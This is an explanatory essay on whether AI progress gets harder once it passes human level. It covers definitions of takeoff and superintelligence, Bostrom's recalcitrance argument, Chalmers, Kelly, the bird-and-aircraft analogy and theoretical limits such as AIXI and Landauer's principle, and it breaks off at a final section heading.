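# Is AI progress beyond human level harder than progress up to it?

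## What "beyond human level" means and why the pace there matters

"Takeoff" usually means the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) of roughly human ability to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The word also refers to how long the transition takes. Some researchers expect it to take months and others decades. Much of their disagreement is about whether each further improvement gets harder once AI has passed the best people. Some of it is only verbal, because "human level" and "superintelligence" each have several definitions, and the distance between them depends on which pair a forecaster picks.

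### Human level is a band

The human range on a task runs from the performance of an untrained or median person to that of the best person. Its width varies widely between tasks. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives examples. The fastest sprinters run 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre runners, and over a mile the factor is about four. In one sitting of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Chess ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to 2800 for the world champion.

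Part of the variation comes from how ability is measured. A stopwatch gives an absolute measure, whereas the Elo ratings used in chess only reflect who beats whom. The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 800 would score about one point in 100,000 games against a player rated 2800, which measures the gap in their results rather than in their ability. The opening post of an online thread, *discussion how broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, argues that in many cognitive tasks the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world, and that the best chess players seem closer to perfect play than to the median player. A reply points out that where a human ability has an absolute scale, people from far below average to far above it often differ by a factor of only two or three. Both can be right, because a modest edge in raw capacity can be enough to win nearly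 every game.

Anyone who speaks of human-level AI has to specify which humans they are comparing it with. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists the standards people use. One is the ability to practise most professions at least as well as a typical human. Another is the versatility of a well-educated adult across the core mental abilities. The strictest is matching or beating the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

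A different approach is to measure the share of people a system outperforms. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which a system is "competent" at a task if it beats more than half of people, "expert" above 90 percent, "virtuoso" above 99 percent, and "superhuman" if it beats everyone. On this scale, the Go program AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this share separately for ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the common term for AI with broad, roughly human ability.) They would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then plot a profile, since a system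 can be far above the median in one faculty and below it in another. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would have plenty of room to improve within the human range, because 1 percent of adults is tens of millions of people worldwide.

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* roughly estimates how widely human ability varies on technical and scientific tests. It places groups of people on a scale built for AI models, on which a higher score means success on harder tests. The average person scores 0.55, a skilled generalist 1.54, an expert in the relevant field 2.54 and a top performer 4.53, so top performers are as far above experts as experts are above the average person. The leading AI models passed the average person in December 2022 and the domain expert in May 2025. They therefore took nearly two and a half years to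 go from average to expert level, which is half the distance from the average person to a top performer.

Those figures rest on only two to four test results for most groups, and they depend on which tests are included. The analysis leaves out 8 of 38 benchmarks because they are easy for people and hard for machines. When those are included, the average person scores above the domain expert, mainly because nobody had given average people the hard tests or experts the easy ones.

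*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level intelligence" as a definition because humans differ in ability, schooling and access to tools. There is also no agreed list of tasks, no agreed way to combine the results, and no fixed budget of time or resources. This is a fair objection to treating human level as a mathematical property. It matters less for forecasts, because a forecaster can specify the task, the people, their tools and the time allowed.

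### Where superintelligence begins

The upper end of takeoff has its own competing definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, means intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general domains. He distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a summary written for an online reading group on the book, explains briefly:

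- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a digital copy of a human mind that runs 10,000 times faster than the brain and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing organisation. Bostrom imagines an Earth with a million times the population, home to some 700,000 living scientists of Newton's or Einstein's calibre.
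- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, with an advantage over people comparable to the advantage of people over chimpanzees or dolphins.

The first two forms don't require any single mind to be cleverer than a person. Human-level AI would qualify if it ran fast enough or in enough well-organised copies. The worry that nobody has ever seen a working example of far higher intelligence therefore applies most strongly to the quality form. Bostrom also thinks any of the three forms could eventually develop the other two, so a form that is hard to build directly may still be reachable through another.

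A later Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses organisations as the standard of comparison. It defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) as one that exceeds large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using only the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group, and at least ten times faster. The limit on technology keeps the human standard fixed. Without it, people with ever better tools could meet any standard by building an ASI first and giving it the problem.

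The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures from the best individual instead. Its *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines ASI as an AI that is, at every cognitive task, twice as far above the best professional as the best is above the median, with the distance counted in doublings. If the best person in a field is 8 times as good as the median, that is three doublings, so the AI has to be six doublings above the best, or 64 times as good. If the best is only twice as good as the median, the AI has to be four times as good as the best. The smaller the gap between the median and the best professional, the less an AI has to surpass the best to count as ASI.

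Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same measure for AI research, the one skill that feeds directly back into AI progress. Their superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times faster, and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has human researchers. Their superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) has the same speed and number of copies, but its skill exceeds the best human researcher's by twice as much as the best exceeds the median researcher's at a leading AI company.

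### Effort and recalcitrance

Bostrom reduced the speed of takeoff to one relation:

$$\text{rate of improvement in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into making the system smarter, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much effort a further unit of improvement takes. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, notes that the equation is true by definition. It can't be used to forecast anything until someone supplies numbers, but it separates the effort the world is making from the difficulty of the problem, which people easily confuse.

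A toy example shows how much the second can matter. In it, the best people score 100 on an invented scale, superintelligence starts at 200, and the world puts 50 units of effort a year into AI. If every point takes one unit, getting from 100 to 200 takes 100 units, or two years. If each point instead takes 2 units from 100 to 120, and the effort per point doubles with every further 20 points, to 4, 8, 16 and finally 32, the total is 20 × (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) = 1,240 units, or almost 25 years.

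| Cost of a point above human level | Total effort | Time at a steady 50 units a year | Time if effort starts at 50 and doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0.5 | 50 | 1 year | 0.8 years |
| Stays at 1 | 100 | 2 years | 1.3 years |
| Doubles every 20 points, from 2 to 32 | 1,240 | 24.8 years | 4.2 years |

The last column allows effort to grow over time. Progress still slows if each improvement takes much more effort than the last, but growing effort removes most of the delay. Bostrom expected effort to grow, first because success would attract money and people, and later because of what he called the crossover, the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far an ordinary firm is from that point. If Google's staff spend 0.5 percent of their hours on web searches, a search engine that is 10 percent faster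 saves them 0.05 percent of their time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement.

Bostrom thought it unsafe to assume that recalcitrance must be higher beyond human level. Difficulty can fall as well as rise, as in a jigsaw puzzle, which gets harder after the corners and edges are in place, then easier again when few pieces remain. He also saw easy gains available to a machine at human level, which could quickly read what humanity has written or run on more hardware. *Superintelligence 6* questions this, because developers would already have used any such gains on the way up to human level. That is more or less what happened with large language models, which were trained on much of the internet long before they could match an expert. The same summary reconstructs Bostrom's case for a fairly rapid takeoff as a ten-step argument. One step is that recalcitrance will not grow much between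 the crossover and superintelligence, and whether progress beyond human level is harder than progress up to it depends largely on whether that step is right.

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they take. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In the toy case with steady effort, takeoff is moderate if recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, stays constant, and slow if it rises. For a takeoff to finish in a single day, the ratio of effort to recalcitrance would have to be about 730 times what it is in the constant case.

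Estimates of how long takeoff will last are comparable only if they measure the time between the same two events. Bostrom measures from when a machine matches a representative adult with modern sources of information to when it is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure from when AI can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does to when it reaches ASI as they define it. A one-year takeoff by their definition could be part of a much longer one by Bostrom's.

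The time available to notice a takeoff and respond depends on the answer. Governments could test measures one after another if they had decades, but with only a few days they would have to rely on what they had already prepared. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

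### Possible, affordable, quick

The claim that AI will go far beyond human level may mean any of three things. The weakest version is that physics and mathematics allow far higher intelligence. A stronger version is that people could build and run it with the money, chips, energy and data available in the world. The strongest is that it will come quickly once AI reaches human level. Each version presupposes the one before it, so evidence against the first would undermine all three, but evidence for the first doesn't support the other two.

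Theory bears mainly on the first claim, since it can establish the limits of any intelligent system. A single machine that clearly beats the best people at a task is also evidence about that claim for that task, however much the machine cost to build. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems. They suggest that limits on computing power, or diminishing returns to it, might determine how intelligent AI becomes.

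Affordability then depends on how much computing a given gain in ability takes and how fast computing gets cheaper. The brain sets an upper bound on what human-level intelligence has to cost, but there is no known bound for intelligence far above that level. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, larger investment 2.5 and better algorithms 3. They estimate that even without growth in investment, the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. If someone can build a superintelligence but it is too expensive to use at first, it would not necessarily stay that way for long.

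Neither kind of evidence gives a date. Assessing the third claim requires estimates of how fast research effort grows, how fast the problems get harder, and how much of the work AI itself can take over. Past research productivity is relevant, as is the speed at which AI has moved through and beyond the human range in particular tasks. Genewein and colleagues describe two opposing exponential trends, AI's growing contribution to research and the growing effort that each advance requires. The outcome depends on the difference between the two growth rates, which is hard to measure reliably in the early years, and either rate can change.

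## The argument that a missing example makes progress slower

People trying to build human-level AI have billions of working examples of human-level intelligence around them, but there are no examples of anything far smarter. Some infer from this that progress will slow once AI surpasses the best people. The strength of that inference depends on what the human examples contribute to AI progress.

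### What a working example gives an engineer

One benefit of an existing example is that it reassures researchers when their work goes badly. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), describes a long series of optimistic predictions about AI, followed by disappointment and reassessment. Throughout, researchers could be fairly sure that they weren't attempting the impossible, because brains exist.

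The human brain also shows engineers that human-level intelligence, given the right design, requires no more than about three pounds of material and 20 watts of power. There is a similar limit on data, since a scientist who reaches the top of a field at 35 has had about 1.1 billion seconds of experience to learn from, including sleep. These limits apply to running and teaching a mind whose design already exists, but not to finding the design, which took evolution hundreds of millions of years.

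An existing example also gives researchers a design to study, and flight research shows how long that can stay useful. *Advancing flight physics through natural adaptation and animal learning* (2024) traces this research back to Leonardo da Vinci, who tracked gliding birds, described the rising air currents that carry them, and later suggested that vortices and pressure differences might produce their lift. Researchers were still learning from birds in 1970, long after jet airliners had entered service, when Lissaman and Shollenberger studied how birds in a V formation save energy through the airflow from one another's wingtips.

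Finally, human proofs, programs and essays are examples of good output. A learning system can imitate them, and its builders can compare its output with them.

These advantages don't all disappear at once when AI passes the best people. Builders run out of better work for AI to imitate, except in fields where machines have already produced some. They also lose the upper bound on the resources needed. They can still study the brain, but it is no longer an example of what they want to build. They have less assurance that their goal is possible, because they have to rely on arguments rather than on something that already exists.

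The brain's power use remains a useful bound for the speed and collective forms of superintelligence. At 20 watts each, five million brains would draw 100 megawatts, about as much as a large data centre. Engineers who matched the brain's efficiency could run five million human-level workers on that power. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He thinks it would be many levels beyond us even if its algorithms were no better than ours.

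### The argument, premise by premise

With the easier forms set aside, the argument runs like this:

1. People make faster progress towards a goal when they have a working example, because they know that success is possible, what it costs at most, something of how it works, and what good output looks like.
2. Human beings are such an example for every level of ability up to that of the best people. There is no example of a mind of far higher quality.
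3. Nothing else that drives AI progress improves enough at that point to make up for the loss.
4. So AI progress will slow once it has passed the best people.

Someone can accept the whole argument and still think that superintelligence is possible, or even almost certainly possible, because the conclusion is only about speed. In Bostrom's terms, the conclusion is that recalcitrance rises more than optimization power does at the top of the human range.

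People who make the argument usually leave out the third line, which is the hardest to defend. AI that matches the best researchers can join the research at about the time the examples run out, and hardware may still be getting cheaper and investment may still be growing. So the steps could come faster even if the missing example makes each one harder. The first line gives the direction of the effect but not its size. A working example might cut the effort by 10 percent or by 99 percent, and these imply very different takeoffs.

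### Martians

An early online version of the argument focuses on what the builders know. Its author thought superhuman intelligence was overwhelmingly likely to be possible, since we can easily imagine a human who has more working memory and thinks faster. But the author pointed out that we don't strictly know it's possible, whereas we do have a working example of human-level intelligence.

The author was answering people who say that AI has no reason to stop at exactly human level. The author argued that progress might slow there because humans are doing the work, while agreeing that a natural obstacle at exactly that level would be an odd coincidence. If Martians worked on AI, they might slow down as they approached Martian level, which would mean nothing to anyone else. An AI designing its own successor might likewise slow down near its own level. The author didn't believe this very strongly,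 and put the chance that the best AI would stay at roughly human level for at least 50 years at under 20 percent, which was still higher than the chance the author gave for any other level.

This answers the charge of coincidence, but it needs some reason why builders should find it hard to make something more intelligent than themselves. One possible reason comes from Igor Aleksander, a critic of Chalmers, who held that designing a system of greater than human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution can take a route quite different from that of human intelligence, so their users don't need such knowledge.

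Evolution has no intelligence, yet it produced human minds, so no general law keeps a product less intelligent than its maker. In machine learning, people write the training procedure and the procedure finds the solution, often one they can't explain. The builders' ability matters more when they have to judge the result, because if they can't tell a better answer from a worse one, they don't know which changes to keep. This is a significant problem in some fields but a small one in mathematics and games, where checking a proof or scoring a game takes far less ability than finding the proof or winning the game.

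### Kelly's doubt about the room above us

Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology on his blog The Technium, even doubts that AI can get far beyond human level. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* he asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" He argues that because temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, intelligence presumably is too, and its limit might be at or just above our level.

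We can infer little about where a limit is from the fact that it exists. Temperature is one of Kelly's examples of a limited quantity, and the human body, at about 310 kelvin, is far colder than the hottest things in the universe. His question puts the burden of proof on anyone who assumes a vast range of higher minds is possible, but it gives no reason to think the limit is close to human level.

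Kelly also argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. He expects machines to exceed us in many dimensions, but no single machine to exceed us in all of them, because engineers always have to trade one strength against another. He notes that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average human at every physical task.

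If squirrels and calculators already beat us in some dimensions, we aren't at the maximum in those, and it would be strange if we were at the maximum in all the others. The trade-offs are a better objection, but they only count against a single machine that is best at everything, and Chalmers shows that an intelligence explosion doesn't require one. It requires only that some capacity, such as programming ability, helps its owner build systems with more of that capacity, and that the abilities people care about tend to increase with it. An AI that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at comforting children could still drive a takeoff.

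Kelly also asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil answered that each additional level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, so the levels arrive at a steady pace. Kelly takes this to mean that effort is growing exponentially while ability rises only steadily. If Kelly is right, each step takes more effort than the last both below and above human level, so the increase in difficulty does not begin at human level.

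### Methods that can go further

Chalmers offers the most direct argument against a stall at human level. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. An extendible method, in his sense, is one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Chalmers then argues:

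1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, we will soon have the capacity to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. So if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, unless something like a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it.

"Soon" here means within decades, which is slow by the standards of current forecasts. The second and third steps follow from his definition of "extendible", so the conclusion depends on the first, whose truth depends on how people build the AI.

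Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since, as Chalmers puts it, better sex does not make our babies geniuses. Brain emulation, which simulates a particular brain in detail, isn't extendible either, because a more accurate emulation is more like the original brain but no smarter. Chalmers thinks it could still help indirectly, for instance if researchers ran the emulated brains faster or experimented with changes to them. Machine learning, the method that produced today's leading systems, looks much more extendible, because its users can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. It is an empirical question whether machine learning extends past human level when much of the training material is human work.

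The argument is also limited mostly to the step from AI+ to AI++, where there are no examples. Most of the way from AI to AI+ lies inside the human range, from the average person to the best, where there are plenty. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit, and Chalmers agreed that a single method is unlikely to go all the way. But his argument requires only that a method extend slightly past the best people, because he expects the more intelligent systems it produces to find new methods.

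That expectation rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, reaching it takes 49 generations. Chalmers also describes a case in which a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, so the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

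Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, though he leans towards thinking that small differences in design ability produce large differences in what gets designed. He compares Turing, who designed a computer, with an average human, who designed nothing of importance. The comparison is suggestive, but Turing's education and colleagues may also explain some of the difference.

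A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences came up with a parody that shows how the thesis can fail. A superteacher is a teacher whom we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Since teaching teachers is part of the job, a superteacher could teach even better ones, and there should be a teaching explosion, but there hasn't been one. Chalmers suggests that a teacher 10 percent better may not produce pupils 10 percent better, and that the brain's capacity may impose diminishing returns. Teachers can't give their pupils bigger brains, whereas AI developers can build larger models, so the parody is weaker against AI than it looks. But it does show that an explosion isn't guaranteed just because self-improvement is possible in principle.

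### What the absence of higher minds tells us

Most people who find the missing example worrying treat it as evidence that far higher intelligence is hard to reach. They feel that if it were easy, we should have seen some by now. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely we would be to have no example even if such intelligence were easy to reach.

Take two hypotheses. On the "hard" one, minds far above ours are impossible or extremely difficult to produce, so we would certainly see none. On the "easy" one, they take little more than ours did. Let *p* be the probability someone gives the hard hypothesis beforehand, and let *q* be the probability of seeing no higher minds if the easy hypothesis is true. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the hard hypothesis after noticing their absence is

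$$P(\text{hard} \mid \text{none seen}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

*q* is probably close to 1. Animals with brains have existed for more than 500 million years, and our species for about 300,000. The first species able to build a civilisation would find nothing smarter than itself, whatever the upper limit on intelligence, because if a smarter species had come earlier, that species would be asking the question. Suppose that on the easy hypothesis evolution needs ten million years, on average, to get from our level to one far above it. The chance that it would have done so in 300,000 years is then about 3 percent, so *q* is about 0.97.

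| Chance of seeing no higher minds if they are easy (*q*) | Belief in "hard", starting from 20% | Belief in "hard", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 20.5% | 50.8% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 91% |

With the first value, the absence of higher minds is hardly evidence. It would be strong evidence only if such minds would very probably have appeared already and we would have noticed them. The obvious place to look is space, since a superintelligence on another planet could have had millions of years to become visible to us. But we see no aliens of human level either, so we may see no superintelligence only because technological species are rare or far away.

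The ten million years are an invented figure, and what is easy for evolution may not be easy for engineers, or the reverse. An animal whose brain uses more energy has to find more food, while a company can buy more electricity to run a larger model. Minds above human level could therefore be out of evolution's reach but well within ours, so their absence in nature is even weaker evidence about what engineers can do.

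Without an example, people must rely mostly on prior belief to judge whether AI++ is possible. Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument that it is. McDermott had conceded that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence required for civilisation were also the maximum possible. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if the two were even close, because the space of possible computations is vast and evolution has explored only part of it. The statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion also requires that intelligence far above human level be possible, since it has machines designing ever better machines until they far surpass us. Chalmers grants that this process could fail if there are upper limits to intelligence.

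The human example is also less informative about the path up to human level than people often assume. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out, in a commentary that Chalmers discusses, that intelligence may have evolved only a very few times in the universe. We would find ourselves on a planet where it evolved however rare such planets were, so our existence doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. Chalmers notes some contrary evidence, such as the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses. If Shulman and Bostrom's worry is right, AI builders never had an upper bound on how much search it takes to reach human level, so they don't lose one by passing that level.

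Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same example. *super human ai is a very low hanging fruit*, a forum post, argues that since three pounds of matter and less than 100 watts are enough for human-level intelligence, orders of magnitude more of both should be enough for superhuman intelligence. This assumes that extra hardware leads to better thinking, which is part of the dispute. The post's better argument is that humans didn't evolve to do mathematics or programming, so it would be remarkable if the best human mathematicians were close to the best possible.

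### Flight beyond the birds

Aviation is a useful test because engineers had a working example and then went past it. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but no bird flies at the speed of sound. A pilot reached that speed in 1947, 44 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight.

An albatross averages about 12 metres per second over the ground, and its fastest measured speed is about 24, according to AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (2020). An airliner cruises at roughly 250. The difference in load is even larger. Fernandez (2020) gives the Boeing 747-400 an empty weight of 183,523 kilograms and a maximum take-off weight of 396,893, so it can lift more than its own weight in fuel, passengers and cargo. Engineers achieved this with a design that no animal uses. Kelly calls propellers on a fixed wing "alien flying", and he expects artificial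 minds to be just as unlike ours.

On energy efficiency, however, Katja Grace concluded in *flights of wonder* that "Evolution mostly won." She had edited AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), which compared two animals with nine machines. Adjusted for weight, the albatross flew two to eight times as far per unit of energy as the best machine, the 747. Without that adjustment, the monarch butterfly flew 3,000 to 20,000 times as far as the best machine, a model aeroplane that had crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel.

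In October 2022 AI Impacts added one aircraft, the solar-powered Airbus Zephyr S, and the weight-adjusted result reversed. The middle estimates now look like this:

| Flyer | Kilogram-metres per joule | Metres per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

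Aerodynamics can't explain the Zephyr's 50-fold lead over the albatross. In level flight, the energy an aircraft needs per metre equals the drag on it, so a score of 111.7 would mean that the Zephyr's lift was at least 1,100 times its drag. The best gliders manage about 70 times. The explanation must be sunlight, which AI Impacts didn't count as energy used. It also left out the wind, which albatrosses and butterflies rely on heavily. Without the Zephyr, the best machine in the comparison still scores below the albatross, more than 80 years after the Wright Flyer.

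AI Impacts calls this weak evidence about what is achievable, because the sample is small and neither evolution nor the engineers were aiming only at these measures. It still counts against the claim that progress slows where examples run out. Engineers achieved flight at 250 metres per second and with 200 tonnes on board without an example of either, but their aircraft were less efficient than the gliding seabirds they could observe all along. Drag and the demands of paying customers explain this pattern better than whether engineers had a bird to copy.

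Aircraft designers had help that AI developers may lack. Even after their aircraft outperformed birds, they could measure speed with a clock and load with a scale, and they had a theory of how lift and drag change with size and speed. AI developers are in a similar position when they can score a result that no person could have produced, such as a formal proof or a faster program. They are worse off when the only available test is the opinion of people less capable than the system.

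## What theory says about room above human intelligence

Computer scientists have a mathematical theory of intelligence that covers minds far more intelligent than ours, but it is much harder to calculate with than the theory aircraft designers could use to predict how an untried wing would behave.

### A scale with a top

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence, mostly from psychologists, and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. They then turned the phrase into a formula:

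$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
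- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score, its expected reward summed over all environments, each with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the score, so mastering one environment described by a 10-bit program adds as much as mastering about a thousand described by 20-bit programs.

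The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the data is the most likely to be right. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 for the fifth. An agent that prefers simple patterns will do better on average in environments weighted this way.

Legg and Hutter checked that the measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions brought rewards scores higher, since almost every environment has some regularity it can use. Agents that plan ahead score higher still. In one of their games, an agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a large one. Over two turns, climbing earns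 about five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that looks only one turn ahead will never climb.

AIXI, an agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score on this scale by construction. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then works out the futures that could follow from each action and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

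AIXI performs best on average, but not in every environment. Suppose a stranger repeatedly offers an agent $10, but without warning shoots it if it accepts the thirteenth offer. A sensible agent will have learned to accept and will die, while a less intelligent one that missed the pattern may refuse and survive.

### Where people are on the scale

Nobody knows what a human would score. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in very simple environments, but they weren't sure people would do much better than some learning algorithms in complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

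The scale continues above human intelligence. An agent that acted exactly like the cleverest person, but could also recall any string of a million digits, would score higher than that person. Some environments reward such recall, so the agent would collect more reward in those and no less anywhere else.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. Because the weights add up to at most 1, an agent that already does well in simple environments can raise its score only a little. A person might therefore score close to AIXI and still fail at most complex tasks, so the difference between their scores is a poor guide to how much more a better mind could do.

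A more serious objection comes from Hutter himself. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the ranking depends on the reference computer. For any computable behaviour, they could construct a reference computer that gives most of the weight to a world where any departure from that behaviour brings zero reward for ever. With such a computer, a program that always presses the same button can score close to the maximum. An AIXI built around that computer would also keep pressing the button, as long as it expected some reward from doing so, and would score close to the minimum on some other reference computer.

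These computers are contrived, but Leike and Hutter knew of no principled way to pick a natural one. Every reference computer gives a scale with a maximum, but the claim that people are far below it also depends on choosing a sensible computer, which we can only do by judgement. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice. They use the score as a guide to what increasingly broad tests of ability would measure, and don't try to calculate it for people or machines.

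### What it costs to climb

AIXI can't run on any computer, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Programs can approximate it, and more computing power improves the approximation. Genewein and colleagues warn that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power for only linear gains in intelligence.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a program considers every environment it can describe in up to *L* bits. There are about $2^L$ such environments, so each extra bit doubles the work. Going from 30 bits to 60, which is enough to store only seven letters of ordinary text, takes about a billion times as much computing. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that increase takes about nine years.

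Practical systems avoid searching most of the possibilities by making good assumptions about where to look. Chess engines examine a tiny fraction of the possible games and rely on learned judgement for the rest. But assumptions that rule out most of the possibilities may also rule out the best ones. If they do, more computing eventually stops helping, and further progress needs a new design.

Genewein and colleagues see some theoretical support for how developers build AI today. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, so training a large model to predict internet text is a limited version of the prediction that AIXI does perfectly. They think this approach, with planning added, might reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle, but they call the arguments for this "neither complete nor conclusive".

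### Limits that apply to any mind

Some limits apply to any design, however clever. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a message takes at least 67 milliseconds to get halfway round the Earth. A mind spread across the planet could not coordinate its parts faster than that. Within a building 100 metres long, the delay is a third of a microsecond. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second, three million times slower than light, so this limit still allows signalling much faster than the brain's.

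Energy is another constraint. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, which at room temperature allows at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, assumes about ten erasures for each floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step. That gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, roughly three million times the 10¹³ or so that chips achieved at the time. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed this limit.

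The brain isn't close to this limit either. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 1.1 billion seconds at 20 watts, that is about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which is several times more efficient than those chips but more than half a million times below the limit. Even if the 10²⁴ estimate is a thousand times too low, the brain is still more than 500 times below the limit.

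Computational complexity limits what any amount of thinking can achieve. If the work of solving a puzzle doubles with each added piece, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more pieces in the same time. Genewein and colleagues therefore don't expect a superintelligence to play provably perfect chess. They add that this may hardly matter, because approximate methods already play extremely well with a tiny fraction of the computation. Some of the supposed limits are also conjectures. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of this hypothesis that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems produced in 2026.

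A mind also can't use information it doesn't have. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. A child can learn this, and AIXI could do no better. If the coins are biased, a better learner notices sooner and wins more until the other players notice too.

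### Chaos and the value of precision

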